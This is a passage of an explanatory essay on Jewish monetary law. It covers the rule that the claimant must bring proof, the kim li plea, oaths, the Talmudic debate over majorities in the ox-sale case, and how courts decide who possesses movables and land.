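# The burden of proof on the claimant and the "kim li" plea in Jewish monetary law

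## How a rabbinical court decides a dispute about money

Jewish law covers loans, wages, damages and inheritance as well as prayer and diet, and rabbinical courts still apply it to lawsuits about money. When something remains uncertain, the courts decide many of these lawsuits using two ideas. The first is an old rule that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to take money from another person. The second is a plea called *kim li*, roughly "I hold", in which a defendant relies on a rabbi whose opinion would let him keep the money.

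Suppose Simeon holds 1,000 coins and Reuben sues him for them. (Rabbinic writers have long used these two names for the parties to a case.) They agree on all the facts, including who paid whom, when, and on what terms, but disagree about the law. Most rabbinic authorities who have written on such a case would make Simeon pay, but a few would not.

Reuben is the claimant, the party asking the court to transfer the money to him. Simeon is the possessor (*muchzak*). Under the burden rule, the coins stay with Simeon unless Reuben proves his case, but it isn't obvious what Reuben still has to prove, since no fact is in dispute and most of the authorities support him. If the rule covers only uncertainty about facts, it is irrelevant here, and the judges should apply the law as they find it. If it also covers uncertainty about the law, a split among the authorities might be enough for Simeon to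 keep the coins. Simeon argues for this with the kim li plea. He tells the court that he follows the minority opinion and that Reuben can't prove it wrong. Halacha2Go's *The Kim Li Concept*, a short guide for lay readers, has a defendant say this just after the judges have announced that they will follow the majority. Some of the greatest rabbis protested against the plea, according to Yeshiva.co, and it is still disputed.

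Some hold that a few authorities can block many, partly because of where the opinions come from and because nobody has the power to count them officially.

### The layers of the law

The oldest layer of Jewish law is the Torah, the five books of Moses, together with an oral tradition about how to apply it. Around the year 200, Rabbi Judah the Prince compiled that tradition into the Mishnah, a terse collection of rulings and disagreements arranged by subject. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, gave Judah's reasons in the introduction to his own code, translated in Sefaria's *Introduction to Rabbinic Literature Part 1*. He wrote that students were growing fewer, Rome was growing stronger and Jews were scattering, so Judah wanted one text that people could learn quickly and would not forget. Later rabbis' line-by-line discussions of the Mishnah became the two Talmuds, one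 from the land of Israel and one from Babylonia, which Maimonides dated about a century later.

The Babylonian Talmud is the last text that binds everybody. Maimonides bases its authority largely on consent, since all Israel agreed to it and the rabbis behind it were all or most of the sages. Afterwards the people dispersed further, armies blocked the roads, and a court in one country could not enforce its rulings in another. So, he wrote, nobody can force one country to follow another's customs. If a later court finds that an earlier authority misread the Talmud, people should follow whichever argues more convincingly, regardless of which came first.

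A mass of commentaries, letters and codes followed. Communities sent questions to leading scholars and collected the answers into books. Maimonides tried to clear this up with his code, the Mishneh Torah, which gives the law without the debate because he wanted no more of "this one says so and that one says so". His critic Abraham ben David, known to scholars as Rabad, thought this a mistake, for a reason that bears directly on Simeon's case. As My Jewish Learning explains it, a judge who relies on Maimonides may never learn that earlier authorities disagreed, though he might have sided with the others had he known.

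Joseph Karo's Shulchan Aruch, completed in Safed in 1563, became the most widely accepted code of Jewish law. Karo followed the Sephardi tradition of Jews with roots in Spain and, later, much of the Middle East and North Africa. Moses Isserles of Kraków, known as the Rema, added glosses with the Ashkenazi traditions of central and eastern Europe. Printers put the two on the same page, so the standard code often contains two answers. Its section on monetary law, *Choshen Mishpat*, is the last of four. Printed editions surround the text with commentaries, and rabbis have continued to write about the law ever since. A rabbi whose rulings others rely on is called a decisor (*posek*). The authorities who disagree over Simeon's coins are decisors, and they may have lived in different centuries and on different continents.

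In principle, one court could have settled such splits. Maimonides describes the procedure in *The Laws of the Rebellious Ones*, a section of the same code. A person with a doubt about the law asked the court in his town. If its judges did not know, they went with him to Jerusalem and asked the court on the Temple Mount, then the one at the entrance to the Temple courtyard, and finally the Sanhedrin, the high court, in the Chamber of Hewn Stone. Its members debated until they agreed or took a vote, then announced the law. An ordained elder who still ruled the other way in practice faced the death penalty. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin* points out that nobody can enforce that law now, because the high court has not existed since the destruction of the Temple in the year 70.

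Maimonides writes that no disagreement lasted while the Sanhedrin sat, and that disagreements multiplied once it was gone. This seems a little too simple, because an older tradition in the Talmud blames the disciples of Hillel and Shammai for not attending closely enough to their masters, so that the Torah became "like two Torahs" (in Sefaria's translation). Hillel and Shammai taught while the Temple was standing, so some of these disagreements probably began while the Sanhedrin still sat. Either way, no later body has had the authority to settle a question for everyone by vote. The majority against Simeon is counted from the books of decisors who never sat together, many of whom never read one another.

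### What a court can accept as proof

Three judges hear a case about money, which in Sefaria's commentary includes loans, sales, inheritance and gifts. Each party picks one judge. In *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 3 Mishnah 1*, Rabbi Meir says the parties choose the third together, while the other sages say the first two judges choose the third. The Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin 3a-b* (2017) summarizes one Talmudic explanation for the number, which is that scripture points to two judges and the rabbis added a third to prevent a tie. A majority of the three judges decides the case, and their decision settles only that lawsuit.

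Reuben can prove a disputed fact mainly by bringing two witnesses, producing a document such as a bond, or getting Simeon to admit it. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Burden of Proof*, once a creditor has produced a bond, the debtor needs a written receipt or witnesses to show that he has repaid.

A thief may owe two, four or five times the value of what he took, but he pays this penalty only on the testimony of witnesses, and confessing may even free him of it. A claimant whose only evidence is the other man's admission must accept all of it. Suppose Simeon volunteers that his field once belonged to Reuben's father, and adds that he bought it from the father. Reuben must accept the purchase too if he has no other evidence that his father owned the field. If he has witnesses to his father's ownership, Simeon must prove that he bought it.

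A single witness cannot win the case for a claimant, but he can require the defendant to swear an oath. In *Alter Rebbe's Shulchan Aruch*, Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, limits a lone witness to that role in money cases, though such a witness may also speak up to keep someone from breaking a ritual prohibition. An oath puts serious pressure on people who believe in it. Swearing falsely is among the gravest sins in Jewish law, as Torah In Motion's *Shevuot 45* explains, and perhaps this is partly because it requires only words.

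The other standard occasion for an oath is a partial admission. *Shifting The Oath (Gittin 51a)* (Grunfeld, 2016) gives the example of a claim for $100,000 of which the defendant admits half. He pays the $50,000 and must swear that he does not owe the rest; if he refuses, he pays the full amount. This seems strange, since the claimant had no evidence until the defendant admitted half. The Talmud explains that a borrower who is short of cash may not have the gall to deny the whole loan to the man who did him a favour, so he admits half and hopes to pay the remainder later. Under Torah law, a defendant who denied the entire claim went free without swearing.

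By the time of the Talmud, the rabbis had come to think that borrowers were becoming bold enough to deny a debt outright. They also assumed that people rarely sue over nothing. So they imposed a milder oath on the defendant who denies everything, but let him demand that the claimant swear instead. If the one who has to swear refuses, he loses the case.

Torah oaths only ever free a defendant. But the rabbis of the Mishnah drew up a short list of claimants who may swear and collect, a real departure from the ordinary burden. Sefaria's *Mishnah Shevuot* has the details:

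- a hired worker whose employer says that he has already paid him;
- a householder, when witnesses saw the defendant enter his house to seize a pledge without authority;
- an injured person, when witnesses saw him go into the defendant's premises whole and come out hurt;
- a claimant whose opponent the court would not trust with an oath, such as a dice player or someone who lends at interest;
- a shopkeeper who says that he paid a customer's labourers at the customer's request.

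In the shopkeeper's case, the labourers deny that they got anything. The shopkeeper and the labourers both swear, and the employer pays both. A rabbi named Ben Nannas objected that one of the two oaths must be false, and he would have let both collect without swearing. In most of the cases on the list, witnesses or the defendant already confirm part of the claimant's story, and the claimant swears to the rest.

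Exceptions to the claimant's burden of proof still arise. Orlian (2013) answers a man whose fire burned down a neighbour's storeroom and who now faces a claim for $100,000 worth of art. A court may believe the neighbour on oath about the amount if he is the sort of person who would own such things, but not if the man who lit the fire definitely denies the figure. Orlian adds that in practice rabbinical courts now discourage oaths and try to mediate a compromise.

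Witnesses, bonds and oaths help a court find out what happened, but Reuben and Simeon already agree on the facts about the 1,000 coins. Their dispute is about the law, and no witness can testify that most of the decisors have read the Talmud correctly.

### Doubt about money and doubt about ritual

Rabbis have a method for handling unsettled legal questions, but it comes from ritual law. Maimonides writes that when two sages or two courts disagree about whether something is permitted, a person who can't tell which way the law leans should follow the stricter view on a question of Torah law and the more lenient view on a question of rabbinic law. So someone who doubts whether a piece of meat is kosher under Torah law misses a meal by not eating it, but avoids sinning under either opinion.

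Judges cannot settle a doubt in a lawsuit by being strict, because a ruling that is strict for one party is lenient for the other. Israel Lipschutz, a nineteenth-century commentator on the Mishnah, made this point in a remark that appears in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Monetary Law and the Quest for Wisdom*. If the judges take coins from Simeon that he did not owe, they have robbed him, and if they let him keep coins he did owe, Reuben has lost what was his. Lipschutz thought monetary law was so intricate partly because judges must still reason their way to some conclusion.

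The same essay has a story from Yosef Chayim, who wrote the *Ben Ish Chai*, about a man who lost a lawsuit and cried out in anger. The judge asked how he would have taken a ruling about leavened food on Passover that cost him just as much. The man said he would have accepted it in silence. He could bear losing money, but not someone else winning it from him. Ritual rulings can also cost a fortune, but no opponent collects the money.

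Sometimes both kinds of doubt apply to the same animal. The firstborn male of a herd or flock goes to a priest, and its owner may not shear it or work it. In a Talmud passage translated by Sefaria, the rabbis discuss an animal that may or may not be a firstborn. The priest cannot take it, because he is the claimant and has no proof. But the owner may not shear it or work it, because for that purpose he must treat it as a firstborn.

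The rabbis in *Chullin*, the Talmudic tractate on slaughter and the gifts due from it, sort eight doubts about a convert by whether they involve a possible sin or only money. In each, nobody knows whether some event came before his conversion, when the law did not yet apply to him, or after it. If he may owe an offering from his dough, he has to separate it, because eating the dough otherwise could be a grave sin. But he keeps the shoulder, cheeks and stomach of a cow he slaughtered if it is uncertain whether he owes them to a priest. The meat is permitted to him either way, so the dispute is only over who gets the gifts, and the priest can't prove his claim.

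The oddest of the eight cases concerns a firstborn donkey. Its owner may not use it until he redeems it with a lamb, which normally goes to the priest. A convert who is unsure whether this rule applies to his donkey must still redeem it to lift the prohibition, but he keeps the lamb.

Yeshiva.co asks whether a God-fearing person would ever rely on a tiny minority of decisors about kosher food. Such a person presumably would not, and Simeon could be just as careful about money by choosing to pay Reuben. But if the judges made that choice for him, they would be benefiting Reuben at Simeon's expense, so they need another rule for doubts they cannot resolve.

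## The rule that the claimant must prove his case

The rule is that whoever wants to take something from another person must bring the proof (*ha-motzi me-chavero alav ha-re'aya*). Its classic cases, which mostly involve cattle, are in *Bava Kamma*, the Talmudic tractate on damages.

In a simple case, an ox chases a second ox, which ends up injured. Its owner blames the ox that chased it, and the defendant says that the injured ox hurt itself on a rock. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 35a-b* (2016) explains that the defendant pays only if the claimant brings witnesses. Medieval commentators disagreed about what those witnesses must have seen. Rashi seems to have thought that the defendant had some liability even if the second ox hit the rock while running away. Rashba thought that he was liable only if his ox had gored it.

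The defendant may also admit to owing less than the claimant demands. An owner whose ox has no record of goring pays half the damage, and only out of the value of that ox. Once the ox has a record, he pays in full. Suppose one of Simeon's two oxen did 100 coins' worth of damage to Reuben's ox, neither of Simeon's has a record, and nobody can prove which one did it. Simeon owes 50 if it was the big ox, worth 200, but only 30 if it was the small one, worth 30. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia (1906), the court presumes that the less valuable ox did it, so Simeon pays 30.

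Reuben may not get even the 30. Rabba bar Natan held that if a man claims wheat and the defendant admits to owing him barley, the defendant pays nothing, since he denied the wheat and nobody had claimed the barley. In the discussion that Sefaria translates, the rabbis apply this to the oxen. If Reuben insists that the big ox did the damage, he collects nothing, even though Simeon admits that the small one did it. He collects the 30 only if he says that it *might* have been the big one.

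### A dead calf

In the most famous case, an ox with no record of goring gores a cow and kills her. Her calf lies dead beside her, and nobody knows whether she gave birth before or after the goring. If she gave birth after it, the goring killed the calf as well; otherwise, the calf died of something else.

Suppose the cow's owner has lost 100 on the cow and 40 on the calf. The ox's owner certainly owes 50 for the cow. For the calf he owes either 20 or nothing. The Mishnah awards a quarter of the calf's value, or 10, making the total 60. In the Talmud's discussion, which Hadran's *Bava Kamma 46* translates, Shmuel attributes this ruling to a sage called Sumakhos, who divided money in doubt between the parties. The other Sages award only the 50 for the cow, because its owner can't prove that the goring killed the calf.

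The Mishnah adds the reverse case, in which a cow gores an ox and her newborn calf is found beside her. Her owner pays only out of the animal that gored, so it matters whether the calf was still inside her, and therefore part of her, when she gored. Sumakhos lets the ox's owner collect something from the calf if the cow isn't worth enough to cover the half damages. The Sages again give him nothing from the calf, because he has to prove that it was still part of the cow at the time.

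### A verse and a doctor

The rabbis of the Talmud gave two bases for the Sages' rule. Rabbi Shmuel bar Nachmani derived it from Exodus 24:14, where Moses, about to go up the mountain, leaves Aaron and Hur to judge the people and says of anyone with a cause, "let him come near to them". The Hebrew for "let him come near" is *yiggash*. With slightly different vowels it becomes *yaggish*, "let him submit". Read this way, the verse means that anyone with a cause must submit his proof. The rabbis in the land of Israel knew the same wordplay, though Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin 3.8* attributes it to a Rabbi Crispus, quoting Rabbi Hanina ben Gamliel.

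Rav Ashi questioned why the rule needed a verse, since it is common sense that someone in pain goes to the doctor. His point is accepted, and the verse is instead read as teaching that the court hears the claimant's case before the defendant's. (The rabbis of Nehardea, a Babylonian town, made an exception for a defendant whose property is losing value because of the lawsuit.) The rule that the claimant must prove his case therefore rests on Rav Ashi's remark, and later rabbis could reason about how far it went more easily than if it were a command of the Torah.

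The remark explains why Reuben has to start the case. Simeon has no complaint, and nothing happens if Reuben stays at home. The remark doesn't as easily explain why Reuben loses when the evidence is inconclusive, since a doctor doesn't send a patient away just because the diagnosis is only probable. The comparison shows that Reuben must bring some evidence to court, but not how much.

Rav Ashi's argument also depends on Reuben being the one with the problem. If Simeon grabbed the coins from him last week, leaving them with Simeon is hardly neutral. Rav Ashi seems to assume that the situation at the start of the case is the healthy one, and that only a change to it needs a reason.

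Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Two to One Majority Verdict* gives two possible reasons for that assumption. One is that people usually own what they hold, so possession is itself evidence. The other is that possession proves nothing, but a court shouldn't move property without a good reason. The second fits the calf case better. The money in the ox owner's purse is undoubtedly his, and the parties dispute only whether he owes 20 of it. Having coins in a purse is no evidence about when a calf was born. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham also takes the second view in *Statistics and Law*, writing that courts leave money with the possessor even when it is no more likely to be his than the claimant's.

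### "I don't know"

The Sages called their rule "a great principle" of the law, and the rabbis of the Talmud asked why they needed to say so. The rabbis gave two answers, each a case in which one might have expected the claimant to win without proof.

In one type of case, the claimant is certain and the defendant is not. Reuben says that Simeon owes him 100 coins, and Simeon says that he doesn't know. In the debate described in Hadran's *Ketubot 12*, Rav Huna and Rav Yehuda say Simeon must pay, because a certain claim is better than an uncertain one. Rav Nachman and Rabbi Yochanan say he does not have to pay, because money stays with its owner until someone proves otherwise.

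Rav Huna's view is stronger than it may seem, because people usually know whether they have borrowed 100 coins. If one man is sure, and the other ought to know but can't say, the first is probably right. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Bari ve-Shema* attributes this explanation to Rashi and the Tosafists, medieval scholars, mostly French and German, who wrote glosses on the Talmud. It contrasts them with Eliezer ben Nathan, a twelfth-century German rabbi, who didn't treat Reuben's certainty as evidence. In his view, a possessor must both hold the money and have an answer to anyone who challenges his possession, and a man who says "I don't know" has no answer. *Shavua Matters Kesubos 12* cites some later rabbis who put it more simply, saying that every claim in court needs a counterclaim and Simeon hasn't made one.

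These explanations lead to different results when Simeon has a good excuse for not knowing, for example if his ox is said to have done damage while he was in another town. The Tosafists held that in such cases even Rav Huna would let the possessor keep his money. That makes sense if the contrast between the two claims is evidence, since Simeon's ignorance is no longer evidence of anything. On Eliezer ben Nathan's view the excuse shouldn't matter, because Simeon still has no defence to offer.

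The Tosafists' distinction may also explain why Rav Yehuda, who passed on the Sages' rule about the calf, makes Simeon pay here, although that rule supposedly holds even against a claimant who is certain. The owner of a goring ox may well not have been in the field when it gored, whereas a borrower was present when he borrowed.

An older ruling by Rabban Gamliel seemed to contradict Rav Nachman. A groom discovers that his bride is not a virgin. She says that she was raped after their betrothal, and he says that it happened before, in which case he married her under a mistake and owes her less under the marriage contract, or nothing. She knows when it happened and he can only guess. Rabban Gamliel believed her, although the groom held the money. Rav Nachman replied that, besides her certainty, she had two supports that a man who simply says "you owe me 100" lacks. First, she could have told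 a less shameful story, that she had lost her virginity in an accident, so she had little reason to make up this one. Talmudic scholars call this kind of argument a *migo*. Second, she had a presumption on her side, that her body had stayed as it was until something showed otherwise.

It isn't clear whether Rav Nachman gave a claimant's certainty no weight, or some weight but not enough. Medieval rabbis tested this with the case of an animal wandering in a public place that neither party is holding. Rabad thought Rav Nachman would give it to the party who was certain, but Nahmanides, a leading thirteenth-century Spanish authority, thought he would not.

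Rav Nachman's view became the law. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *One Who Is Unsure Whether He Owes*, under the Shulchan Aruch Simeon takes the milder rabbinic oath, swearing that he doesn't know whether he owes the money, and then keeps it. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century commentator, thought the oath essential. Without it, he argued, nobody would swear to a denial again, presumably because they would all say they didn't know.

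But if Simeon says that he borrowed the 100 coins and can't remember whether he repaid them, he has to pay the full 100, and Reuben doesn't even have to swear. Both men agree that there was a debt, and Simeon has to show that it ended. If he later remembers that he did repay it, Isserles would believe him on oath, though Solomon Luria, his contemporary in Poland, would not.

Karo also cites authorities who would make Simeon pay if a single witness says that he borrowed the money. Simeon would have to swear that the testimony is false, and he can't do that if he doesn't know whether he borrowed it, so he has to pay.

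### Most people buy an ox to plough

The other case is about statistics. Reuben buys an ox from Simeon, and it turns out to gore. Reuben wants his money back because he needed an animal for ploughing, and this one is no use for that. Simeon says he sold it for slaughter. Rav and Shmuel, the leading Babylonian rabbis of the early third century, disagreed. Rav cancelled the sale and Shmuel let it stand.

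The rabbis who discussed their dispute first ruled out everything else that might decide it. If Reuben only ever bought oxen for ploughing, his habit would settle the question, so they assumed that he bought them for slaughter too. A plough ox normally costs more, so the price would show which kind he was getting, and they assumed that meat prices had risen until the two cost the same. They also assumed that Simeon had enough money to give a refund, because otherwise Reuben might have to take the ox as repayment anyway. The only evidence left was that most people who buy an ox want it for ploughing. Rav thought this was enough. In Sefaria's *Bava Batra 92b*, Shmuel answers that judges follow the majority in ritual matters but not in money matters.

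Reuben had little to lose if the sale stood. Joshua Falk, an early commentator on the Shulchan Aruch, noted that nobody may keep a goring ox alive, so Reuben would slaughter it, sell the meat and buy another ox. Since oxen for plowing and oxen for slaughter cost the same, he would lose mostly time.

The Jerusalem Talmud has the same two rulings but not the principle. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit 5.3*, the buyer is a broker, so his trade doesn't show what he wanted the ox for, and the rabbis there don't explain the dispute in terms of majorities. Perhaps Rav and Shmuel disagreed only about oxen, and later rabbis in Babylonia derived the general rule from their dispute.

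Those rabbis checked the two views against older rulings, and more of them seemed to conflict with Rav's. One ruling concerned a widow or divorcee who says that she married as a virgin, which would entitle her to 200 dinars instead of 100. She has to bring witnesses who saw her go to her wedding with a veil or with her hair loose, as virgins did. But most brides were virgins, so on Rav's view she shouldn't need witnesses. A rabbi named Ravina defended Rav's view by saying that people talk about most weddings of virgins. Nobody remembers this woman marrying as a virgin, so she may well not belong to the majority.

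They also raised the case of the dead calf. Most cows bear live calves, so it would seem that Rav should assume the goring killed this one and charge the ox's owner the full 20. The reply in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 93* is that the ox might have come at the cow from the front and frightened her into miscarrying, in which case its owner would not be liable. The fact that most cows bear live calves therefore shows only that something went wrong, not that the goring caused it.

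The hardest case for Rav was flaxseed that a buyer sows but that never sprouts. The Mishnah rules that the seller owes the buyer nothing, even though most people buy flaxseed to sow and only a few buy it to eat. The rabbis conceded that they could not reconcile this ruling with Rav's view, though they found another early teacher who agreed with Rav. A seller of garden seeds that nobody eats must give a refund, because everyone buys them to sow.

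The flaxseed ruling is one reason to prefer Shmuel's view. Another, as Abraham notes, is that the law usually follows Shmuel in money matters. Dafyomi.co.il's *When Can One Say That He Sold an Ox for Shechitah* traces Shmuel's ruling through the medieval codes, including Maimonides's, to the Shulchan Aruch, under which Simeon keeps the money even if most people buy oxen for ploughing.

### Why a majority is not enough

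This puzzled the Tosafists. Courts rely on majorities even in capital cases, where they assume, for instance, that a woman gives birth after nine months because most women do. The Tosafists asked why a majority can help convict someone of a capital crime but cannot decide who gets the price of an ox. They answered that the majority in the ox case must be weaker than others, but they did not say why.

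Joel Sirkis, a seventeenth-century Polish rabbi, suggested that they should have counted buyers rather than oxen. Suppose three big farmers buy ten oxen each for ploughing, and twelve households buy one each to eat. Thirty of the 42 oxen are for ploughing, but twelve of the fifteen buyers want meat. If the question is what a given buyer wanted, the majority is on Simeon's side. The point is clever, but it depends on what the market was actually like, and the Talmud's wording is that most *people* buy for ploughing.

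Abraham reports a more general explanation by Shimon Shkop, a Lithuanian Talmudist of the early twentieth century. Shkop distinguished majorities that come from nature, like the length of a pregnancy, from those that only reflect what people happen to choose. Buying an ox for meat is not unusual, so the fact that most buyers want an ox for something else does not refute someone who says this one was sold for meat. Abraham compares this to a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. One of the hundred is on trial, there is no other evidence, and he says he was the one who stayed out of it. Abraham argues that what the other prisoners decided to do proves nothing about him.

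The statistic still has some value as evidence, though, because anyone who had to bet would bet that this prisoner joined in. The ox case also fits the argument poorly, because the choice in question was Reuben's and he says he made the usual one, while Simeon claims he made the less common one. Shkop's argument works better as a limit on what a court may do with a statistic than as an account of how strong the statistic is as evidence.

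Elsewhere the Tosafists gave a broader reason, which *A Two to One Majority Verdict* also discusses. A majority makes one answer more likely but doesn't remove the doubt, and a court can't take money from its possessor while doubt remains. This explains Shmuel's ruling without claiming that buyers are hard to predict. This reason would also rule out majorities from nature, which Shkop would allow.

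The contrast with ritual law makes sense because "follow the majority" is a rule for deciding what to do, not simply a way of estimating chances. Gabbay and Koppel (2011) argue in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning* that such rules guide people when they don't know the facts. If someone finds a piece of meat in the street, it is kosher as long as most of the town's butchers are, all else being equal, whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The finder has to decide whether to eat the meat, and the rule settles the question. In a lawsuit, judges who don't know the facts already have a default, which is to leave the money where it is.

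### What does move money

A claimant can collect on the strength of witnesses, a document or an admission, though sometimes only part of what he claims. In a case from Sefaria's *laws of litigant oaths*, Reuben claims 100, Simeon says that he owes nothing, and witnesses testify to 50. Simeon pays the 50 and swears that he doesn't owe the rest. According to a passage on Sefaria, a craftsman who disagrees with his employer about their agreed fee must prove his figure to collect it. If he can't, the employer swears and the craftsman loses the difference.

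A *migo*, a majority or a presumption is generally not enough on its own to prove a claim. The early sages disagreed about whether strong circumstantial evidence could be an exception. If an ox was found gored to death beside another ox known to gore, most of them would not conclude that the second ox had killed it. Rabbi Acha disagreed, holding that if a male camel in rut was rampaging among other camels and one was found dead beside it, the rutting camel had clearly killed it. The rabbis said that Shmuel could accept this view and still refuse to follow majorities, because Rabbi Acha relied on the behaviour of that particular camel, not on what most camels do.

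Facts about the particular sale can therefore prove the claim even though the statistic cannot. Under the Shulchan Aruch, Reuben gets his refund if Simeon knew that Reuben normally buys oxen only for ploughing, or if the price was clearly that of a plough ox. Luria accepted the price as evidence only if the two kinds of ox differed greatly in price. One later commentator held that if Simeon didn't know about Reuben's habits, Reuben had to tell him, and treated a buyer who says nothing as someone who might want either kind.

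Weaker kinds of evidence may also be enough when combined. The Tosafists let the price decide a case, even against the possessor, when the majority supported the same conclusion. *Bari ve-Shema* suggests that Rabban Gamliel ruled for the bride because her certainty and her *migo* were together enough to take money from the groom, though neither would have been enough by itself.

If Reuben took the ox on credit and hasn't paid yet, he holds the money and Simeon is suing him for it, so Simeon has to prove that he sold the ox for slaughter. If Simeon can't, Reuben keeps the money, even though the doubt about the ox is the same as before.

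## Who counts as the possessor

Judges cannot apply the burden rule until they know which party is the possessor. Usually it is the person holding the disputed object. But someone who has lived in a house for two years may still have to prove that it is his.

A person can count as the possessor in three ways. He may be physically holding the property. He may be its prior owner (*mara kamma*), the last person who certainly owned it. Or, if the property is land, he may have used it for three years without the prior owner objecting. Which of these prevails depends on the kind of property.

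### Coins, debts, cloaks and land

Coins are the simplest case, because whoever holds them is the possessor. A debtor likewise possesses the money he owes until he pays it, so a creditor who sues is asking the court to take it from him. In a teaching that Sefaria translates, a worker who sues for wages must prove his case if the employer denies hiring him.

Even a debtor who admits the debt remains the possessor. In Sefaria's *Bava Batra.6a*, a man agrees in front of witnesses that he owes 100 dinars. When the lender asks for the money the next day, the man says he has paid, and he does not have to pay again. He would have to pay if he said he had never owed anything, since the witnesses heard him admit the debt.

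Physical possession also decides most disputes about movable goods. Suppose Simeon has a cloak that Reuben says he lent him. Reuben brings witnesses who know that the cloak used to be his, but Simeon says he bought it. Maimonides, in *Toen veNitan Chapter 8*, part of his laws on claims, lets Simeon keep the cloak after swearing the milder rabbinic oath.

Maimonides makes an exception for things made to be lent or rented out, such as large brass pots for banquets or the bronze jewellery inlaid with gold that brides hire. If such a pot is in plain view at Simeon's house and witnesses know it as Reuben's, Reuben swears and takes it back. Maimonides complains that many people, including great sages, had stretched this exception to anything people commonly lend, which would cover every cloak and bed. He excludes a ritual slaughterer's knife from the exception, even if the owner has lent it several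 times, because the possible damage to it is worth more than the rent.

Oddly, Reuben does better by saying he rented Simeon the pot than by saying someone stole it. If Reuben says it was stolen and Simeon says he bought it from a third man, Simeon keeps it without swearing an oath, because Reuben isn't accusing him of anything. Reuben can get the pot back only if there was already a well-founded report of a theft, and then he must refund what Simeon paid for it.

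Prior ownership of movable goods matters mainly when nobody is holding them. In Hadran's *Bava Metzia 100*, a man swaps his cow for a donkey, and the cow turns out to have calved. Nobody can tell whether she did so before or after the swap. The rabbis first ask whose property the calf is standing on. The answer is that it is in a marsh belonging to neither man, so they ask why it doesn't go to the cow's original owner, who certainly owned it as a fetus. (The Mishnah divides the calf, which they put down to Sumakhos.)

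The Talmudic Encyclopedia, excerpted in the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Resolving Uncertainty Amidst Competing Claims*, reports two explanations of why the current holder beats the prior owner. Some authorities think holding is stronger than prior ownership. Others think prior ownership is only a substitute for holding. It lets judges treat the original owner as if he had the calf in his hands, which they can't do when someone else actually has it.

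In disputes over land, the prior owner prevails over the current holder. Suppose Simeon lives in a courtyard, rents out rooms and knocks down walls, and Reuben claims that Simeon is only his tenant. According to Maimonides's *Toen veNitan Chapter 11*, if Reuben has no witnesses that the courtyard was ever his, Simeon swears an oath and keeps it. If Reuben has such witnesses, Simeon must leave unless he can prove that Reuben sold or gave it to him. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Chazaka of Three Years* suggests two reasons why land is treated differently from movable property. Simeon doesn't physically hold the courtyard as he would a cloak, since it stays where it is whoever lives there. Land also remains identified with its owner even while someone else occupies it.

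### Three years without a protest

Simeon can answer Reuben's witnesses with his own witnesses, who saw him use the land in the ordinary way for three years in a row. Reuben must have been able to find out about this use and must not have protested. Simeon must also swear that he bought the land or got it as a gift. The Mishnah in Sefaria's *Bava Batra.28a* applies the three-year requirement to houses, dovecotes, bathhouses, olive presses, irrigated fields and slaves, among other kinds of property.

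Reuben can protest by telling two witnesses that Simeon is a robber and that he, Reuben, will take him to court. He may do this in another country, because "your friend has a friend" and word will reach Simeon. But he must mention the lawsuit, or Simeon could take the remark as a mere insult. If a war has cut the roads between them, even ten years of use won't help Simeon, since Reuben may never have heard that Simeon was there.

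Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, explained the three years by saying that people look after a deed for only about that long. The *Ketzot ha-Choshen*, an eighteenth-century commentary, found this inadequate because it explains why Simeon has no deed but provides no evidence for his claim.

Rashi held that the rabbis had made a special rule to protect buyers. Asher ben Yehiel (the Rosh), a German authority who moved to Spain in the early fourteenth century, thought that this rule then created real evidence. Everyone knew that an owner who kept quiet for three years would lose his land, so nobody would keep quiet unless he had sold it. Nachmanides thought that the owner's silence was evidence from the start, but that the missing deed counted against the occupier only for the first three years.

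Nachmanides's view has a problem, because silence only makes a sale likely, and under Shmuel's rule a court can't take property from its possessor on a likelihood. One possible answer is that Reuben's silence makes Simeon the possessor without proving the sale, so Reuben becomes the claimant.

The Tosafists imagined an owner who says that the occupier stole the land. The owner has a *migo*, because he could have made the safer claim that he had sold the occupier only the produce. They gave two reasons why this *migo* fails. The first is that the owner's silence is as good as witnesses that there was no theft. The second is that a *migo* can't take property from a possessor, and after three years the occupier is the possessor.

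### Rav Nachman and Rava

The need to choose a baseline is clearest in a case from Bava Batra 29 (translated by Sefaria). A man asks the occupier of his house what he is doing there. The occupier says he bought the house from him and has lived there for the required three years. The owner replies that he was away in distant settlements and knew nothing about it. Rav Nachman tells the occupier to go and prove his years of use. Rava objects that the burden of proof is on the claimant, and that the owner is the claimant because he wants to take the house. On the reading in Hadran's *Bava Batra 29*, Rav Nachman even wanted the occupier to disprove the owner's excuse for not protesting.

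Rav Nachman and Rava both accepted the burden rule but disagreed about which litigant was the claimant, so quoting the rule couldn't settle their argument. Rav Nachman seems to have started from the time when the house certainly belonged to the original owner, which the occupier had admitted by saying that he bought it from him. Rava started from the day of the lawsuit, when the occupier was living in the house.

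The same two rabbis seem to switch sides in another case, as the rabbis of the Talmud noticed. A man agrees to sell all the property of Bar Sisin but holds back one piece of land, saying it is Bar Sisin's only in name. Rav Nachman ruled for the buyer. Rava objected that the burden of proof was on the claimant, which in this case favoured the seller.

The *Babylonian Talmud* explains that Rava consistently ruled for whoever held the property at the time. Rav Nachman considered what each man was relying on. The seller had offered the property of Bar Sisin, and this land went by that name, so the seller had to show that the name was misleading. The occupier of the house was relying on his three years there in place of a deed, and a man who relies on a deed has to show that it is valid.

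Maimonides also makes the occupier bring the witnesses, which seems right for houses. Under Rava's approach, anyone who moved into an empty house could claim to have been there for three years, and the absent owner would have to prove that he hadn't.

Rav Nachman took a similar line in a dispute about rent. A landlord lets a property for "12 dinars a year, a dinar a month", and the year turns out to be a Jewish leap year, which has thirteen months. The extra month is free if the yearly price governs, but costs a dinar if the monthly price does. Dafyomi.co.il's *Safek Bechor Behemah* reports that Shmuel could not decide between them, so he went by possession on the day of the claim. If the landlord claims at the start of the month, he still possesses the property, so the tenant must pay to use it. If he claims at the end, the tenant has already used the property and keeps the dinar, which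 is still in his possession. Rav Nachman disagreed. He held that land stays in its owner's possession throughout, so the tenant must pay even if the landlord claims at the end of the month.

### The priest and the lamb

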